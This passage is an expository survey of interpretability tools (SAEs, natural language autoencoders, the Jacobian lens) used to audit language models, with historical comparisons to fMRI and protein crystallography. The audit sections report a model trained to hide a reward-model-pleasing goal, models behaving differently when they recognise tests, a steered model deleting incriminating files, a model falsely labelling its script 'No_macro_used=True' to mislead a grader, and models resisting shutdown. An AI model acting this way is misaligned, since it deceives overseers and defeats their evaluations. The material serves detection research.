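Korznikov's team asks anyone presenting a new SAE design to train the three baselines on the same data, run the same tests on all of them, and report the gap for each measure separately, using several seeds where possible. Each of the team's SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card, so three baselines would add about 36 hours to each comparison. That is reasonable for a paper on a new design, but repeating it for every SAE in a public suite would take a lot of computing time.

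Chanin suggests more varied datasets, more careful training of the probes inside each test, and a repeatable way of choosing which latents to test. He also cites a proposal by Song and others to report how consistently latents recur across seeds. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend different evidence for different claims. To support a label, for example, researchers should test the latent on texts that resemble its usual examples but should not activate it. Researchers who claim that an SAE is useful should compare it with other methods given the same information.

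SynthSAEBench lets designers test SAEs against known features, but its results do not always agree with SAEBench's. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it, TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka did worst, although Matryoshka had led on most of SAEBench's measures. The team kept the settings from its own synthetic experiment, which may not have suited every design. SynthSAEBench also relies on the assumption behind SAEs that activations are sums of feature directions. If a language model represents some properties in another way, an SAE could do well on the synthetic data and still miss those properties.

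## Which methods laboratories use to audit their own models

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it might behave badly in ways that ordinary tests miss. Interpretability tools that help with this are useful outside interpretability research, regardless of their benchmark scores. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which built many of the tools, chose the cases and wrote the reports.

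### A model with a hidden goal

In 2025, Sam Marks and other researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its goal was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks's team first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and hide that it was doing so. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a company blog post, the model also acted on the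 other five.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Only the three teams with the training data found the goal, and Maxim AI attributes their success to the invented documents they discovered in it.

The teams' methods included SAEs, but these may have served mainly as another way to search the data. Google DeepMind argued in a December 2025 statement that a small part of the data was obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", meaning a search by topic. A later experiment by Bricken and others supports this criticism, because an automated auditor succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents.

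### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Auditors of Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, faced a problem that nobody had planted in the model. In tests that tempted it to misbehave, the model almost never did, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. If its good behaviour depended on recognising a test, the results might not hold in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators from two outside research organisations also contributed to the published assessment.

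Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company's researchers looked for this dependence inside the model. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of one training checkpoint, then compared how strongly its latents activated in an early version and the final model. On one set of tests, the latent whose activation rose most was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". They measured activation on the prompts alone, so the latent could not have been reacting to the model's own remarks about tests.

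The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE latents. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's activation at the last token from the other's.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
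|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Google DeepMind's summary gives a misalignment rate of roughly 8% with steering, which matches the first row. This was the highest rate in 14 attempts on one set of tests, and most of the other directions gave between 0% and 5%. Eight failures in 100 prompts are also compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The effect is unlikely to be chance, because steering along ten random SAE latents of the same size produced no misaligned actions.

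Steering could still have caused misbehaviour that the unaltered model would never show. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the written reasoning that usually precedes such an act, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that steering might simply have impaired its reasoning. The steering directions might also have mixed ethical concepts with awareness of tests. The researchers thought this less likely, because neither the paired prompts nor the latents' typical examples concerned good or bad conduct. They found no evidence that the model was trying to deceive its evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test might just make it pay more attention to its ethical principles.

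Google DeepMind also wrote that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, which SAEs did not beat. Anthropic's written account does not name the direction that produced the 8–9%. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the "fake or suspicious content" latent and the fictional-versus-real vector both increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The comparison was not controlled, because the researchers adjusted steering strengths by hand and scaled the two kinds of vector differently. The card therefore gives no evidence that SAEs were better for steering, but the researchers used them to identify what had changed during training before anyone had specified a concept, which they could not have done with a pair of prompts.

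Another method in the audit needed no activations at all. Logit diff amplification, which the card credits to researchers at Goodfire, exaggerates the difference between two models as they write:

$$\text{amplified logits} = \text{new} + \alpha(\text{new} - \text{old}).$$

If a token has a logit of 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one, amplifying the difference with $\alpha = 1$ raises its logit to 4. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 made remarks about tests more frequent and often made them appear earlier in the response. This result agreed with the SAE comparison.

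These findings affected how much Anthropic trusted its behavioural tests. The company concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but was still at least about as well aligned as its predecessors. It chose safeguards for the release based on separate tests of dangerous capabilities. In the card, Anthropic recommends making audits of a model's internals a standard part of pre-release testing.

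### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Anthropic continued to use steering vectors and SAEs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It still found it "unwieldy" to read transcripts through SAE latents, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax. Anthropic fellows tried training SAEs on activations averaged over each turn of conversation, which gives researchers far fewer values to read.

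Fraser-Taliente's team took a different approach, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An SAE compresses an activation into a few numbered latents, while an NLA compresses it into a few paragraphs of text. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in place of a token and writes a description $z$. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

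$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2.$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs it degenerated into gibberish even as the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the team first had another Claude model summarise the preceding text, then trained both models on the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

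In the Opus 4.6 audit, NLAs helped researchers trace why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the reply, in one case before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

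In another case, researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with latents for "ends with 91" active on the original problem. It also showed that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own answer. The graph was a useful check because it does not depend on what a second language model writes.

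In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, NLAs pointed to possible deception. One task prohibited macros, which are small reusable pieces of code, but the model used one and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its script. The NLA descriptions, but not the model's own text, contained reasoning about misleading a grader. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, confirms that the card has a section on the model's internals.

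### When the description is wrong

NLA descriptions often include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a particular source that was not in the text. Researchers can check such details against the text, but they cannot do the same for claims about what the model was representing internally. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might also infer something that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for broad themes that recur over several tokens, because these were more often true among the claims the team could check.

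The team also tested whether NLAs detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. It took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag about 40% of transcripts. It flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text.

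Rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to lower these rates, and steering towards or away from test awareness moved them in the expected direction. This is reasonable evidence that NLAs track something relevant, but the rates do not measure how strongly a model suspects a test. For example, on an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test.

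Fraser-Taliente's group then returned to the model with the hidden goal. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents, and gave them to an automated auditor in various combinations with other tools. With the NLA, the auditor could identify the cause of the behaviour without access to training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

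Simple search was still very effective when the auditor searched the right data. When the auditor had only the data from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. The auditor did worse when it had all the data, because it mostly searched the later stages.

The NLA result also has limits. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the study. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers also revised the grading rules because the earlier grader had undervalued evidence from inside the model, and they checked the new rules against 22 hand-graded reports.

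### The J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read activations as words that takes less computation. The lens estimates what an activation is likely to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an activation by the output matrix $W_U$, much as Neuronpedia does to list the tokens that a latent promotes. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because later layers change how the model encodes information.

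The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix $J_{\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_{\ell} = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{token scores} = W_U\,J_{\ell}\,h_{\ell},$$

leaving out some rescaling. The derivative measures how a small change at position $t$ would alter the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. Gurnee's team averaged it over a thousand prompts, so that the matrix captures a general tendency and not the use of a concept in one text.

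Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), but the output matrix's row for "spider" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of zero. If the later layers typically turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), multiplying by $J_{\ell}$ makes the same change and the score becomes 1.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compared the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available for conscious thought. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their queries. The two neuroscientists' questions about the draft provided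 some outside scrutiny but were not an independent replication.

The list of words is the useful part for auditing. In the hidden-goal model, the lens produced "reward" and "bias". In another model, trained to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it produced "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour, as steering had done in Sonnet 4.5. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens alone also cannot distinguish between a model planning a trick and one thinking about tricks for some other reason.

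### Auditing tools on a public test

*AuditBench* (2026) gives a broader measure of how often auditing tools help than a few chosen audits can. Researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, and an automated investigator examined them with 13 sets of tools. Anthropic reports that the most effective tools overall used a second language model to write varied prompts, without looking inside the target model. Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly with the easier targets.

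Some tools produced accurate evidence that did not improve the investigator's final answer. The investigator might use a tool too rarely, miss the relevant output, or draw the wrong conclusion from it. This is partly a weakness of the investigator, and an expert might do better with the same evidence. The test also predates NLAs and the Jacobian lens.

Anthropic released the models, the investigator and the code, so anyone can test a new method on them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used them to test a method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and keeps only the largest component of the difference. The paper reports substantial improvements on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. An auditor needs both sets of weights to use the method.

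### What outsiders can run

Researchers outside a laboratory can now try most of these methods, but usually on different models:

| Method | Use in an Anthropic audit or study | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Suppress awareness of tests | Compute them for any open model |
| SAEs | Find what changed during training | Use public suites, but they need saved versions of a model to study its training |
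| Attribution graphs | Check an explanation of one answer | Run circuit-tracer on supported open models |
| NLAs | Suggest explanations, detect unspoken awareness of tests | Use the released code and NLAs for some open models |
| Jacobian lens | Look for unspoken plans and suspicions | Browse results for open models on Neuronpedia |

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project at MATS, a research training programme, that resembled the Sonnet 4.5 steering work and used models trained to behave differently during evaluations. The idea behind NLAs did not depend on private models either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

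Less is public about the internal methods Google DeepMind and OpenAI use when deciding whether to release a model. Google DeepMind has developed linear probes for Gemini, in keeping with its preference for simple methods. OpenAI's research on sparse circuits, described earlier, uses specially trained models, so it does not show how the company audits its commercial ones.

Laboratories therefore seem to be converging on shared ideas more than on shared software. Anthropic develops methods on its own models and then publishes versions for open models, and it now does so quickly. Circuit-tracer came out nine weeks after the attribution graph papers, and the NLA code came out with the paper. But the SAEs and NLAs that Anthropic used to audit Claude are useless to anyone without Claude's activations. Barez and colleagues already include the Jacobian lens in their survey of the field, but they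 warn that partial or incorrect understanding of a model can create false confidence.

Even a leading laboratory may lack access to the internals of another laboratory's models. Google DeepMind researchers found a prompt change that stopped models from resisting shutdown in an experiment. When Palisade, a research group, reported that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, the Google DeepMind team could only speculate about the reason because it couldn't examine those models' internals.

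## How fast shared tools arrived compared with brain imaging and protein structure

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in July 2025. Shared tools appeared over roughly the same period. Whether they came unusually fast depends on when the field began and how long other sciences took to go from first results to shared tools, and then to tests of those tools.

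### Five milestones

The table counts from *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues published in March 2020.

| Milestone | Example | Date | Time since *Zoom In* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits analysed by hand | *Zoom In* | March 2020 | – |
| Widely used public library for language models | TransformerLens | 2022 | 2–3 years |
| Large public set of trained components | Gemma Scope | July 2024 | 4 years 4 months |
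| Common benchmark for those components | SAEBench | March 2025 | 5 years |
| Outside test of those components | AxBench | By March 2025 | At most 5 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. Lin and Bloom rebuilt Neuronpedia for SAE researchers in early 2024, so smaller dictionaries were probably public before Gemma Scope. The AxBench team did not help build Gemma Scope, but it was also promoting its own method. If machine-written labels count as a shared product, the first outside test came much sooner. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's neuron labels in 2023, the year they came out.

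The gap between a laboratory's result and a public tool has shrunk for individual techniques. It was almost ten months for Gemma Scope and nine weeks for circuit-tracer, and there was no gap for natural language autoencoders. But Anthropic released the two newer tools itself, so those gaps mostly reflect when it chose to publish. EleutherAI and Goodfire had their own code for attribution graphs within five months of the papers, which better shows how fast outsiders could work.

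Public tools also reproduce only part of what the early researchers did. A circuit discovery program can list the connections that matter, but it doesn't rebuild the circuit with hand-set weights, which is how the curve detector team tested its explanation.

### An earlier start

A history that starts in 2020 leaves out an older community, as Saphra and Wiegreffe argue in *Mechanistic?* (2024). By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing studies of what language models represent internally. Most of the models they studied were recurrent networks, because the transformer did not appear until 2017. The researchers trained probes on activations, studied attention patterns, and linked individual neurons to sentiment or grammar. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018, and a leading NLP conference added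 an interpretability track in 2020.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that circuits were new in computer vision. But when circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they didn't engage with the existing field, which already had similar goals and methods. For example, Nanda's guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing a model's factual knowledge, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

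Sparse dictionaries also have a longer history. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work on sparse encodings going back to 2018, five years before *Towards Monosemanticity*. The early work was on word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers regardless of context. By 2022, De Cao and others were making sparse interventions inside language models.

The choice of starting point changes the answer considerably:

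| Starting point | Years to TransformerLens (2022) | Years to Gemma Scope (2024) | Years to SAEBench (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early NLP studies of model internals, 2016 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Sparse word vectors, and Olah's first curve detectors, 2018 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| *Zoom In*, 2020 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit, 2022 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The two SAE papers, 2023 | – | 1 | 2 |

Six years from the first studies to a widely used library is not especially fast. Saphra and Wiegreffe have published in the older tradition and have some interest in seeing it recognised, but the dates of the papers they cite are easy to check. Their history covers methods and findings more than software, so it is better evidence that the ideas were old than that comparable tools existed.

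The 2016 date also depends on how "mechanistic" is defined. In the narrowest technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, mechanistic work must identify causes inside the network. A probe does not do this, so many of the early NLP studies would not count. SAE studies that describe latents without intervening on them would not count either.

The older community was also quick to test its own methods. By 2018 and 2019, two or three years after the first probes, researchers had found that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on partly random SAEs in 2026. Their title, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, echoes that of a 2018 paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Anyone who knew this literature had a reason to try random baselines as soon as SAEs became popular.

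### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Most known structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers pass X-rays through a crystal of the protein, measure how the rays scatter, and build an atomic model that fits the pattern. The first protein structures were published in 1960.

Helen Berman helped set up the archive that followed, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), and *The data universe of structural biology*, by Berman, Vallat and Lawson (2020), gives its history. At a meeting in June 1971, Walter Hamilton offered to host the archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The PDB was announced in *Nature New Biology* that October, 11 years after the first protein structures. It began with seven structures, according to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*.

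Sharing data took effort. The file format followed the 80-column punched card, and the archive sent out copies on magnetic tape. Depositing a structure was voluntary, so Tom Koetzle, who became head of the PDB after Hamilton's death in 1973, wrote to crystallographers to encourage them to deposit theirs. In the 1980s almost 200 researchers signed a petition calling for structures to go into the PDB. The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989, and eventually nearly all journals in the field required authors to deposit their structures.

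Those guidelines asked for the positions of the atoms but left the structure factors optional. Structure factors are the processed X-ray measurements, and outsiders need them to check whether a model fits the experiment. A common check compares the measured strengths, $|F_{\text{obs}}|$, with those the model predicts, $|F_{\text{calc}}|$:

$$R = \frac{\sum \big|\,|F_{\text{obs}}| - |F_{\text{calc}}|\,\big|}{\sum |F_{\text{obs}}|}.$$

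If three measured values are 100, 60 and 40, and the model predicts 90, 66 and 36, the differences add up to 20 and $R$ is 20/200, or 0.10. The version called $R_{\text{free}}$ uses only measurements that the researchers set aside while fitting the model, so they cannot lower it just by fitting noise.

The PDB did not require structure factors until 2008. Its managers then convened a Validation Task Force of crystallographers, partly because some entries looked fraudulent. The task force tested possible checks on about 70,000 structures and published its recommendations in 2011. By then the archive was 40 years old, and it received 9,250 new structures that year, more than in its first 25 years combined.

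The 40-year figure overstates how long structures went unchecked. PDB staff looked for obvious errors from the beginning and later checked features such as the geometry of the atoms, and $R_{\text{free}}$ dates from 1992. A systematic set of checks that compared structures with their original measurements and with one another came late.

The PDB also shows how hard it is to replace a shared standard. Its old format could not hold the largest structures in one file, and researchers published a more flexible one, mmCIF, in 1997. But hundreds of programs used the old format, and people found it easy to read. Software developers did not agree to switch until 2011, and the PDB began requiring mmCIF for all X-ray structures in 2019. TransformerLens's hook names, which identify many public SAEs, could cause a similar problem on a much smaller scale.

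### Functional brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany brain activity. *Functional mapping of the human visual cortex by magnetic resonance imaging* claims the first fMRI maps of brain activity in people performing a task. In seven people shown a light, blood volume in the primary visual cortex rose by about 32%. Two American centres independently observed the blood-oxygen effect in people within a few months of each other in 1991, according to *Functional MRI in Radiology*. In June 1992, Kwong, Belliveau and colleagues published one of the first full studies, *Dynamic magnetic resonance imaging of human brain activity during primary sensory stimulation*.

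A shared analysis program already existed by then. Ashburner's history *SPM* (2012) explains that Karl Friston began Statistical Parametric Mapping (SPM) around 1991 for positron emission tomography (PET), an older technique that tracks a radioactive substance in the body. Researchers had been drawing around brain regions by hand and averaging the signal inside each one, which reduced hundreds of thousands of measurements to a few. SPM instead tested every voxel, or small cube of the image, separately. Friston's group gave the program to collaborators and other laboratories, and within a few years it was the most popular way to study changes in blood flow. The 1995 version added features for fMRI.

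Testing every voxel creates a statistical problem. If a program tests 100,000 voxels and accepts a 5% chance of error on each, it will find about 5,000 "active" voxels in a brain where nothing is happening. Researchers therefore try to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance that an analysis with no real effect reports any effect at all. One popular method, which SPM included from 1994, looks for clusters:

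1. Keep only the voxels that pass an initial threshold, such as $p < 0.01$.
2. Group neighbouring voxels that passed into clusters.
3. Calculate how large a cluster would have to be to appear by chance, anywhere in the brain, in only 5% of analyses.
4. Report the clusters that are larger than this.

The third step depends on how similar neighbouring voxels are. The usual calculation assumed that this similarity decreased with distance, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve.

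In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested this calculation on resting-state scans of 499 healthy people. They either analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task or compared randomly assigned groups, so any significant result should have been false. They ran 3 million such analyses using SPM and two similar packages, FSL and AFNI. With 1,000 analyses per setting, a valid method's error rate should vary by chance between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

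With an initial threshold of 0.01, the error rate was 50% or more in some cases. A stricter threshold of 0.001 made it much lower, though usually still above 5%. In real scans, distant voxels are more similar than the Gaussian curve allows, and smoothness varies across the brain, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the calculation predicts. Tests of single voxels were conservative. *Cluster failure* also reported that permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the data to see what chance produces, mostly gave the right error rate.

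### The correction and the replies

The original article stated that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, and the press took this to mean that all of them might be wrong. The figure was actually an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. In NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Thomas Nichols, one of the authors, said he regretted it and made a rough calculation of the number of papers affected:

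$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600.$$

The four fractions are the share of papers that contained data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those that set an initial threshold of 0.01 or looser. The journal at first declined to publish a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests.

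His data show how much a program's defaults can matter. In a sample of about 480 studies, 53 of the 68 done with FSL used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 done with SPM. The looser threshold was FSL's default.

SPM's developers objected to how some people had interpreted the result. Flandin and Friston (2017) argued in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method failed only with a low initial threshold, and that this failure was already well known. Critics also thought the imaginary tasks were unrealistic, partly because every participant had the same task timings. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also called *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the results depended heavily on the resolution to which researchers resampled the images.

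In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tried new designs, including one that gave each person different timings, but the error rates did not fall. They found that veins and other sources of noise had affected some of their permutation tests, and that cleaning the data largely fixed this. They lowered the estimate of affected papers to about 2,500 out of 23,000, but could not tell which of these were wrong because few researchers had shared the data needed to repeat the analysis. Strong effects would probably survive a better method, but effects that had barely passed the old test might not.

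The two sides are now closer. In *SPM*, a review marking the software's thirtieth anniversary, Zeidman, Ashburner and colleagues (2025) write that Eklund's results showed the method working correctly with SPM's default settings. Nichols is a co-author of the review. "Correctly" slightly overstates this if false-positive rates at the stricter threshold also tended to exceed 5%, but it is fair to say that the most serious failures came from a setting SPM did not recommend.

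The audit was late either way. Cluster testing had been part of SPM for 22 years, and Eklund's team said nobody had validated the most common methods on real data in the 25 years since fMRI began. Part of the delay was in people noticing, since Eklund and his colleagues had published quite similar results years before 2016 without attracting much attention, according to Discover's *Cluster Failure*.

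### From tool to audit

For each field, the next table gives the first results, a widely shared tool or archive, a common standard or set of test data, and a prominent audit.

| | Mechanistic interpretability | fMRI | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | 2020 | 1991 | 1960 |
| Shared software or archive | 2022 | 1995 | 1971 |
| Common standard or test data | 2025 (SAEBench) | 2010 (public resting scans) | 1989 (deposition guidelines) |
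| Prominent audit | 2025 | 2016 | 2011 |
| First results to shared tool | 2 years | 4 years | 11 years |
| Shared tool to audit | 3 years | 21 years | 40 years |

Interpretability was not unusually quick to produce a shared tool. The four-year gap before fMRI had one disappears if we count the PET version of SPM, which some early fMRI researchers used. If we date interpretability from 2016, it took longer than fMRI to get a common library.

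The fields differ much more in the time from tool to audit. The table's three years, counted from TransformerLens, overstate the delay for Gemma Scope, because AxBench tested its SAEs less than eight months after their release. Miller and others published their criticism of circuit faithfulness scores in 2024, a year after ACDC. Chanin audited SAEBench 14 months after its release, although he was one of its authors.

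Shared tools arrived faster in interpretability partly because they are easier to copy. A crystallographer in the 1970s had to wait for a tape, while anyone can now download an SAE within minutes. Computers are also about 50,000 times faster than when SPM began, by Zeidman and colleagues' estimate, so a test that needs thousands of runs is now routine.

Neural networks are also easier to experiment on than brains. Nanda told Wiblin that researchers can change one activation in a network and keep everything else the same, whereas nobody can rerun a human brain under exactly the same conditions. Eklund's audit relied on hundreds of brain scans that other groups had collected and made public. Interpretability researchers can create a test case with nothing to find in an afternoon by randomising a network's weights or part of an SAE.

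Protein structures are easier to check than SAE features because the atoms in a crystal have real positions, and X-ray measurements constrain any model of them. The PDB can therefore report how well each structure fits its data and how it ranks against the rest of the archive. An SAE's reconstruction error, which resembles $R$, was a poor guide in Korznikov's synthetic tests to whether the SAE had found the true features, and nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against. Researchers auditing SAEs have therefore been quick to show that a score is unreliable, but they cannot identify which latents in a public suite are correct.

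The three fields also shared different things. The PDB stores finished results, which makes it more like Neuronpedia than TransformerLens, while SPM is a program that produces results. Two comparison fields are too few to establish how fast shared tools normally arrive. The fMRI problem lay in a setting that thousands of papers had used for years. Most public SAEs are less than three years old, and some of their faults may take as long to notice.
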